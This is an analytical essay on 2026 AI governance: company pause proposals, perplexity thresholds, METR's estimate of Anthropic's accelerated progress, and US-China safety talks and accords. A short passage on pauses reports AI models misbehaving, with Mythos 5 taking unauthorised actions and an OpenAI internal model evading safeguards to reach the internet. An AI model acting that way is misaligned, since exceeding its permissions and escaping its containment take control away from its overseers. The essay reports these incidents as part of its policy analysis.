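The rule also exempts safety work, and Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety. What counts is hard to judge, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can also make it a better research assistant. An embedded evaluator could check individual cases.

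OpenAI's preferred measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model assigns probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ to the words that actually come next, its perplexity is exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*). A model that gives every correct word a 1 in 20 chance has a perplexity of 20, and a better model has a lower perplexity.

A perplexity score is much easier to compare than a phrase such as "severe risk". But scores would be comparable only if companies tested their models on the same text, divided it into words in the same way and kept it out of their training data. Later training can also teach a model to use tools or plan an attack without improving its perplexity. And language models already predict text better than people do, so perplexity alone cannot show how far a model exceeds human intelligence. Altman and Brockman would use it alongside other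 evaluations, and much of the assessment would depend on those.

Altman and Brockman named no threshold. In his own post, quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. He and Brockman said society must decide how far AI should surpass people, but they gave government no role and mentioned no law, regulator or treaty. This omission leaves unclear who would tell OpenAI that it had reached a limit. It does not prove that the company now opposes regulation, since OpenAI wanted an authority with the power to inspect in 2023 and Altman welcomed federal safety requirements in September.

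The two proposals are compatible. OpenAI could adopt a 14-day wait, and Anthropic could publish its perplexity figures. Neither would need a waiver, because each would be acting alone. Altman and Brockman did not say whether OpenAI would introduce a waiting period.

### Pauses and releases

| Date in 2026 | Company | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Summer | OpenAI | Paused some training for just over two weeks after the Hugging Face attack |
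| Summer | Anthropic | Paused training of unreleased models for several weeks |
| Early September | OpenAI | Began releasing GPT-6 Astra to a limited group |
| 22 September | Anthropic | Released Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Late September | OpenAI | Paused training and evaluation of its most capable models |
| Mid-October to 18 November | Google | Released four Gemini 4 models |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
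| 30 November | Anthropic | Announced the delay to its next training run and a hold on general releases of new frontier models |

According to The Tribune, The Washington Post observed that OpenAI and Anthropic kept releasing advanced models after calling for a slower pace. The criticism is partly fair, because sales of those models help pay for the next ones. But releases are a poor measure of how fast a company is developing AI. A company may have finished training a model months before releasing it, and it can slow its releases while quickly developing models that only its own staff use.

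The reasons for the pauses differ too. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's summer pause followed two incidents, including one in which its Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions. OpenAI paused in September after an internal model evaded safeguards to reach the internet. Pausing after an accident shows that a company takes accidents seriously, but it would have had to fix the fault anyway. Anthropic said that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted the delay announced in November. If so, that delay is better evidence of willingness to slow down.

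### How fast Anthropic was moving

On 5 November, between Amodei's two essays, METR published an estimate of how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's researchers had worked with the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed staff. The data covered training, computing power and the test results of unreleased models.

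METR compared how fast Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number grew before and after October 2025. Since then the index had grown 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Allowing for other uncertainties, METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's conclusion that Anthropic had made about two years of progress, at the old rate, in one year.

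METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but warned that this share was very uncertain. If the estimate is right, Anthropic would have worked at about 1.2 times its old speed without AI, rather than 1.9 times. Staff mostly used the models as assistants. In informal polls, they reported being around 12 times as productive with the best internal model, but METR considered this very weak evidence.

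The estimate could be too high, because the index measures tasks that are easy to check and because progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Readers also cannot examine much of the evidence, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material and, according to METR, removed most of what METR had found most useful.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He said the work had begun well before the company's commitment to embedded evaluators and was separate from it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his defence of the redactions, in which he accepted that they made METR's work harder to check but argued that explaining what was driving the speedup would show other developers how to go faster. The trade-off between transparency and security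 is particularly awkward here because Anthropic was withholding the cause of the problem it wanted evaluators to watch.

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, questioned METR's independence, calling it "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff", according to Townhall. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* says that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to their models. The finding was embarrassing for Anthropic, which had just called for a slowdown, but it may also have appealed to investors, who were about to be offered the company's shares.

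The report does not show that Anthropic broke its word. Most of the period it measured came before Amodei's call on 12 September, and he cited the acceleration as a reason for the call. But Anthropic completed another internal model in September or October, so it did not stop at once. The November delay is also small compared with the speedup. A company working at 1.9 times its old pace would still average about 1.7 times the old pace over a year if all progress stopped for six weeks. Work on existing models continues during a delay in pre-training, so the delay should lower the average by less than that.

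According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. If she is right, the promises Anthropic attached to that threshold are no longer far off. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stood under the policy.

### Favourable and sceptical readings

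Nvidia and Meta can say they never pretended to agree. Huang may sincerely think the predictions unscientific, and Zuckerberg may sincerely distrust a new regulator. A sceptic would add that Nvidia profits from the race and that Meta, which is not among the leaders, would find it harder to catch up if the pace of development were limited. Both companies signed the White House Accord, and their motives will be clearer once their auditors start work.

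Musk has been consistent, supporting a pause in 2023 and a slower pace in 2026. But neither statement obliged his company to do anything, and in 2023 it was just getting started. He could show that he meant it by naming evaluators. Nadella did slightly more by announcing a code for Microsoft's own models. A sceptic would say that a code a company writes for itself fulfils none of the three steps, and that Microsoft, which sells other developers' models, has less to lose from a slowdown than the companies that build the most advanced ones.

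Google is harder to judge. Hassabis proposed independent testing two months before Amodei's essay, and his company has been working on the body that would organise it. He never promised a pause, so Google broke no promise when it released four frontier models in about five weeks, but his endorsement of the "direction" did not prevent those releases. In September, Logan Kilpatrick, a Google manager, said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, which Amodei wanted to slow. Google did not sign a November declaration in Paris whose signatories agreed to some independent testing and early warnings. Anthropic and OpenAI signed it, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

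OpenAI matched Amodei's first step on the day he proposed it, and it says its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. By publishing perplexity figures, it also gives competitors information it used to keep private. A sceptic could argue that OpenAI's pauses followed its own accidents and that its November proposal sets no numerical limit. The case for viewing OpenAI's response favourably would be much stronger if it published its first threshold before any of its models was close to crossing it.

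Anthropic has accepted the most restraint without being forced to by an accident. According to Business Standard, the company says the delay let it move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security problems. Tech Trenches reports that Amodei claims to have given up much of a several-month lead by holding back an earlier model, Mythos, from February to June. Sceptics can reply that Anthropic chose the length of each delay, still released its commercial products before its share sale, and is moving about twice as fast as before. They also question its evaluators. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the first, Accenture, $1 billion over five years.

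Anthropic has said it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its safety and security by January. That statement would be easier to believe if Anthropic published its standard beforehand and let an evaluator it does not pay report whether the company had met it.

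## How Washington and Beijing have answered AI safety proposals

The American and Chinese governments have been responding to each other's ideas about AI safety since 2024, and in September 2026 they also had to respond to ideas from AI companies. The two governments have agreed several times to hold talks and have agreed to one rule in writing. Neither has publicly accepted a joint limit on how capable its AI may become or how fast it may develop.

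### Geneva and Lima, 2024

In November 2023, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that their officials would discuss the risks of AI. The officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans wanted to discuss the danger of people losing control of advanced systems. According to participants, the Chinese delegates turned the conversation to American export controls, which limit the AI chips China can buy.

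The official accounts partly support this. The White House described the exchange on AI safety as constructive and said the Americans had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. Beijing also called the talks constructive and said its delegates had objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement, and they had not held a second round by the time Biden left office in January 2025.

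In Geneva, China engaged without making commitments and changed the subject, which is a common way to stall. But Washington had announced before the meeting that it would not negotiate over its technology restrictions. To Chinese officials, the Americans must have seemed willing to discuss every aspect of AI except the policy that hurt China most. A government that cannot buy the best chips may also suspect that warnings about dangerous AI are an excuse to keep the restrictions. A White House technology official helped lead the American delegation, while the head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America led the Chinese one, which suggests that Beijing saw the meeting more as part of its relations with the United States than as a technical consultation.

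The United States, Britain and France had promised that humans would keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, and in May 2024 an American official publicly invited China and Russia to do the same. China matched its rivals' commitment on 16 November, when Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need for human control over that decision. Both governments included the commitment in their written accounts of the meeting.

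The promise was easy for both sides to make, because no leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war and neither government can check the other's command system. The sentence agreed in Lima covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not the programs that detect an attack, choose targets or advise the person who decides. If a warning system reports that missiles will land in ten minutes and recommends a counterattack, a president who orders one after a minute has kept the promise, even though nobody has had time to find out whether the software was right. Still, later negotiators can build on a sentence that appears in both governments' official texts, and the Geneva talks had produced nothing similar.

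### Paris and Shanghai, 2025

At an AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration calling for open, inclusive, safe and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", and warned against excessive regulation. A British spokesperson said the text lacked practical clarity about global governance and did not do enough to address national security.

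The American and British governments both refused to sign the declaration, for nearly opposite reasons. Vance objected to international caution about AI in general, while the British complained that the declaration was too vague and left out hard questions. The declaration set no limit and required no tests or inspections, so China gave up nothing by signing it and the refusals did little direct harm. A defender of the American refusal could also argue that it was more candid than signing a text the government did not intend to follow. Amodei, whose own proposals came 19 months later, called the summit a missed opportunity.

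At a conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, probably to be based there. Alongside the proposal, the Chinese government published an action plan that called for risk testing and sharing information about threats. But much of Li's case was about access to the technology. He warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies.

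Washington had published its own AI plan three days earlier, promising to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. In September, Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology adviser, told the United Nations Security Council that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. He did not name the Chinese organisation, but his position ruled out joining it.

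The Chinese proposal was probably a one-sided offer rather than one designed to be rejected, since Beijing plainly wanted the organisation to exist. If the United States had joined, it would have entered a body that China had designed and was likely to host. If it refused, China could present itself as the more generous power, particularly to countries that buy AI from others. Washington had reason to be wary, but instead of refusing outright, it could have accepted the part of the plan about testing and threats, and asked what tests China had in mind and who would see the results. Because it did not ask, nobody learned whether the safety clauses had any substance.

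### The dialogue and the incident channel

The next attempt began in May 2026, when Trump visited Beijing. He and Xi agreed to open a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to People's Daily's *AI for good* (2026). The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC he doubted there would be any discussions if China were leading the race. He expected the United States to write its own best practices and values into the rules and then take them to the rest of the world.

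In June, the Chinese state newspaper People's Daily accused American institutions, technology companies and politicians of smearing China's AI industry and deliberately putting up barriers to cooperation. The accusation looks like an early attempt to shift blame in case the talks failed. But it did not criticize Trump himself, which made it easier for the talks to go ahead. On 24 July, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said that China was willing to work with the United States to carry out what the two leaders had agreed on AI, according to Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026).

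The two governments held their first conversation four months after agreeing to talk. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported on 24 September that they had just held their first AI dialogue, though she must have meant the first since Trump returned to office. Xi was at the White House that same day. Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic of discussion but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and that China wanted this too (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Xi used the visit to urge safeguards that would keep AI under human control (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026).

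A government's description of its rival's position is poor evidence when the rival has just said something else. Trump may still have been right in a narrow sense, because Xi was asking for a principle and may have been as content as Trump to postpone actual rules.

At the summit, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and to continue their dialogue, with the next exchange on risks and benefits due by November (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Unlike the understanding on military AI that Bessent described after the Shenzhen meeting in November, the incident channel appeared in written statements from both capitals. The two sides did not specify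 what counts as an incident or what they would have to disclose.

A channel of this kind could prevent an accident from turning into a confrontation without requiring either country to slow down. Suppose Chinese officials find an American AI agent inside a hospital's computer network, and at first think it equally likely that the intrusion is an accident or an attack. Suppose also that Washington would report 80 per cent of accidents, and would falsely report 20 per cent of attacks as accidents. If Washington reports an accident, the chance that it was one rises to 80 per cent. If Washington stays silent, the chance falls to 20 per cent, so the channel also makes silence more incriminating.

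If Washington would falsely report attacks as accidents 80 per cent of the time too, Chinese officials would learn nothing from a report. They would need details that an attacker would not want to hand over, such as a record of the agent's instructions and actions, but those details might reveal how American systems work. Trump's remarks after the summit are discouraging, since he told reporters that a country in the lead does not "open it up" to its rival.

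He also ruled out a slowdown, saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" because it led by at least a year and China wanted to stop its progress. This is a sound objection to an American pause that China does not join. If the United States had a 12-month lead and paused alone for six months, its lead would shrink to six months. If both countries paused for six months, and each could check that the other had, the lead would still be 12 months, so Beijing would have more reason than Washington to object to a mutual pause.

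Under a common ceiling, by contrast, both governments would bar only systems more advanced than the best American one. China could spend the six months catching up, and the American lead would again fall to six months. The choice between a pause and a ceiling therefore matters as much to the two countries as to two companies of unequal strength. Trump did not distinguish between them in his objection, and no American official had publicly offered Beijing either one.

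Bessent thought the American lead made talks possible, while Trump thought it made restraint unnecessary. Together these views leave little room for an agreement on limits, since the United States would not need one while it was ahead and could not expect talks once it was behind. The strongest defence is that the two men were discussing different measures, because a country can want shared warnings and tests at any stage of a race and still refuse to slow down.

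### What the Shenzhen meeting produced

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping the technology under human control, according to The Straits Times. Such an exchange could let each country learn how the other looks for dangerous capabilities without seeing its models. Bessent also warned against illusions about the differences between the two governments.

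Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. The table compares what American officials described before and after the meeting to the Chinese government's account in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

| American description | Chinese account of 19 November |
|---|---|
| The two sides will exchange methods of testing models before release (Bessent, 10 November) | Nothing on testing |
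| They have agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents (Bessent, 10 November) | Nothing on the channel, which Beijing had announced in September |
| Humans will be involved in military decisions that use AI (Bessent, 20 November) | Xi said that AI should always remain under human control, without mentioning weapons |
| The two countries will create "joint guardrails" (Trump, 20 November) | Xi called for more communication and coordination against AI's safety risks |

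The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that, in the Chinese account, both sides had pledged greater cooperation on AI. This is a generous reading of Xinhua's text, which attributed the sentence on AI to Xi alone and reported no reply from Trump. According to Xinhua, the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole. The White House had not yet released its own account when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared.

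The 2026 understanding about military decisions would cover far more than the 2024 Lima promise if it is real, but the evidence that the two governments agreed to it is much weaker. It rests on what Bessent told a television interviewer, whereas both governments wrote down the same commitment in 2024.

The two presidents also had an easy opportunity to put something about AI in writing when Vladimir Putin joined them in Shenzhen that day and the three leaders issued a four-point declaration. The *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), published in full by Xinhua, reaffirms that a nuclear war must never be fought and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but none of its points mentions AI. The leaders could have added the sentence from Lima about human control of nuclear weapons, this time with Russia's agreement. Perhaps Putin would not have accepted it,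 or perhaps nobody had prepared it, since the declaration also covers petroleum and the International Criminal Court and looks like a collection of whatever the three governments could agree on quickly.

On 20 November, back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails, the two of us", because AI might be "too super". So far this is only an agreement in principle. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that he gave no details of what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply them.

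The announcement is still a little more informative than most such statements, because Trump had insisted eight weeks earlier that guardrails would help China win the race. Some of his supporters will dislike the change. Events at home may explain why he made it. KJZZ connected the announcement with a growing number of technology failures in the United States, after which Trump had replaced the White House's cyber director. Voters in both parties had also shown in the midterm elections that they opposed unlimited growth of data centres. Under that pressure, Trump might have become more worried about AI, or might only want to look as though he had.

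### Chips and safety

Three days before the two presidents met, the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, called the American measures "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*. China's Commerce Ministry threatened to retaliate.

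Complaints about export controls took over the conversation about AI risks in Geneva, but apparently not in Shenzhen. CNA noted that the Chinese account of the meeting did not mention chips, and Xi still raised AI safety. If Beijing still required relief from export controls before it would discuss safety, new controls in the week of the summit gave it an ideal occasion to demand that relief. That it apparently did not is the best evidence that its position has changed since 2024.

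The evidence is inconclusive. The Straits Times took Xi's remark that the two countries should manage unresolved disagreements constructively as a veiled reference to the new controls. Xi also had reasons unrelated to AI to be friendly, including a tariff truce that expires in January, and saying that AI should stay under human control was an easy way to be polite to a guest.

The controls are harder to reconcile with the American side's friendly statements, because a government that wants its rival's cooperation does not usually tighten restrictions in the week of a summit. But Washington had never offered to relax them in return for cooperation on safety, so it broke no promise. According to The Straits Times, Bessent argued that the promise about military decisions was unrelated to competition, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese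 models already used in cyberattacks. Amodei's essay had combined the same two ideas, strict limits on chip exports and an understanding with authoritarian governments about safety.

Cui Fan, a Chinese professor of trade, said in Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) that the United States seemed to want the two countries to manage risks jointly while it kept its technological advantage. His description seems accurate. The same article called three-way talks on nuclear arms neither fair nor realistic while China's arsenal remained much smaller than the American and Russian ones. Beijing could use the same argument against any limit on AI that would preserve the American lead.

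### What the governments told the companies

Amodei's 12 September 2026 call to slow down included requests that only governments could grant: mandatory outside evaluators, legal help with coordination, and an understanding with authoritarian states.

Trump had rejected the idea by 14 September, writing that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. He was not responding to any particular request. The best argument for his position is that elected leaders should decide how much risk the country takes, and that a president can act faster than a new agency. But in an emergency, a president would still need someone to tell him what is happening inside the companies, which is what the evaluators were for.

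David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told the companies that wanted to slow down to "go ahead". He no longer spoke for the government, but it was shrewd to accept the companies' offer and challenge them to prove that they meant it. Some of what Amodei wanted did not depend on Washington, and Anthropic later delayed a training run without asking anyone. But Sacks's answer did not address the request for common rules, because permission to slow down does not help a company that is afraid of doing so alone.

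A more substantial reply came on 29 September, when Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's company promised to maintain internal controls, use outside auditors and set up board committees to oversee the work. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

| What the companies had asked for | What the accord provides |
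|---|---|
| Laws that bind every frontier developer | Voluntary promises by six companies |
| Evaluators with access like an employee's | An external auditor for each company |
| Help in agreeing on a slower pace | Nothing |

The accord was a counterproposal in which Trump replaced the law that Amodei and Altman had wanted with a promise from the companies, and left out any limit on speed. The auditors will depend on the companies that hire them, like the rating agencies in Gomez's comparison. If a signatory's model causes a disaster, the government can also blame the company by pointing out that it had given its word.

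The case for the accord is that a president cannot pass a law by himself and Congress might have taken years, whereas Trump had six signatures within 17 days of the essay, including those of Meta and Nvidia, whose leaders had shown no interest in Amodei's plan. The end-of-December deadline for hiring auditors also gives outsiders one date to check. A company that has named a capable auditor by then and described what the auditor may see will have done something useful. If companies miss the deadline and nobody in the White House complains, the accord will look more like a way to head off regulation.

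Trump's language softened later in the autumn. He said "I don't mind guardrails" before joint guardrails with Xi were announced. Yet at the summit in Shenzhen he still promised to oppose "any form of globalist regulation", as VOA reported, while calling AI almost completely good and adding that "we have to watch it". He may accept rules that he negotiates himself and reject those that an international body would write, or he may not have made up his mind. In either case, a company cannot tell from these statements what the law will require of it next year.

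Congress may give the companies a different answer. The Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and Democratic Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, which goes well beyond what Amodei requested. Trump could veto a bill with those measures, and his opponents might send him one because they expect a veto, as in Groseclose and McCarty's model.

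Beijing had less reason to answer the companies, since none of them is Chinese and most of the essay concerned American rules. Beijing often attributes American technology controls to a Cold War mentality. That charge fits the part of Amodei's plan that would deny China advanced chips, but it does not address the part about an understanding between governments. Xi came closer to addressing that part when he called for human control of AI at the White House in September and again in Shenzhen. He proposed no test or limit, but his calls were compatible with what Amodei wanted, and more so than anything Trump said before November.

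In May, four months before the essay, Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks between their governments, so those talks cannot be a reply to the companies.

### Stalling, caution or slow movement

Beijing probably would not gain by stalling. The company in Glozman and colleagues' example was waiting for a more lenient regulator, but Chinese officials seem to expect a tougher counterpart later. Analysts told CNA that Beijing regards Trump as a restraint on harder-line people in Washington. He has two years left in office and faces a hostile Congress. If, for example, an agreement were worth 100 to China now and 60 under his successor, waiting would be a mistake even if the talks were certain to survive.

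China could still gain by waiting to negotiate. Its engineers are building their own chips, and its government may prefer to negotiate in three years if it expects to be stronger then. Bessent said that Chinese buyers were ordering few of the American chips they are allowed to buy, which fits this explanation, though he also thought that China was many years behind. Beijing's statements alone cannot show whether the explanation is right. It has twice asked Washington to keep AI under human control but has not published any measure for judging whether a country is doing so.

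In September, Trump said openly that there would be no brakes and gave his reason, so the American government was not stalling on limits then. The risk of stalling has been greater since 20 November, because he has accepted guardrails in general and can now put off the specifics indefinitely.

Both governments have shown few signs of a serious reply. Neither has published a draft text, admitted an inspector or delayed a model for the other's sake. They set a date for the next exchange, but the Chinese account of Shenzhen does not mention that it took place. Bessent has acted as the American spokesman on the dialogue, but he told CNBC in May that chip sales were a matter for the Commerce Department, so he lacks authority over the subject China cares about most. KJZZ also described him as more hawkish towards China than the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, who favoured selling it American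 chips.

Caution explains some of this, since both armies use AI and each government has good reason to fear that the other would use inspections or incident reports to learn its secrets. Caution is a less convincing explanation for omitting steps that would have revealed nothing, such as writing down the promise about military decisions or defining an incident.

The two governments have nonetheless moved, mostly towards sharing information. In Geneva, they could not agree on what to talk about. By September 2026 they had agreed in writing to warn each other of accidents, and in November an American minister was proposing to compare testing methods. On limits, the record is an American refusal followed by an undefined promise, and Chinese statements that nobody has tested with a specific offer. This took 30 months, during which companies in both countries released several generations of models.

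Beijing could find out what Trump meant by his promise of guardrails by bringing a one-page text to the G20 summit in Miami in December, where the two presidents expected to meet again. The text could put Bessent's sentence about major military operations in writing, define an incident and name the officials who would answer messages on the channel. None of this would require an inspector or make the United States lose its lead, so Washington would find it hard to explain a refusal as caution. If Beijing sent no such text, it would be harder to believe that Washington was the only obstacle.
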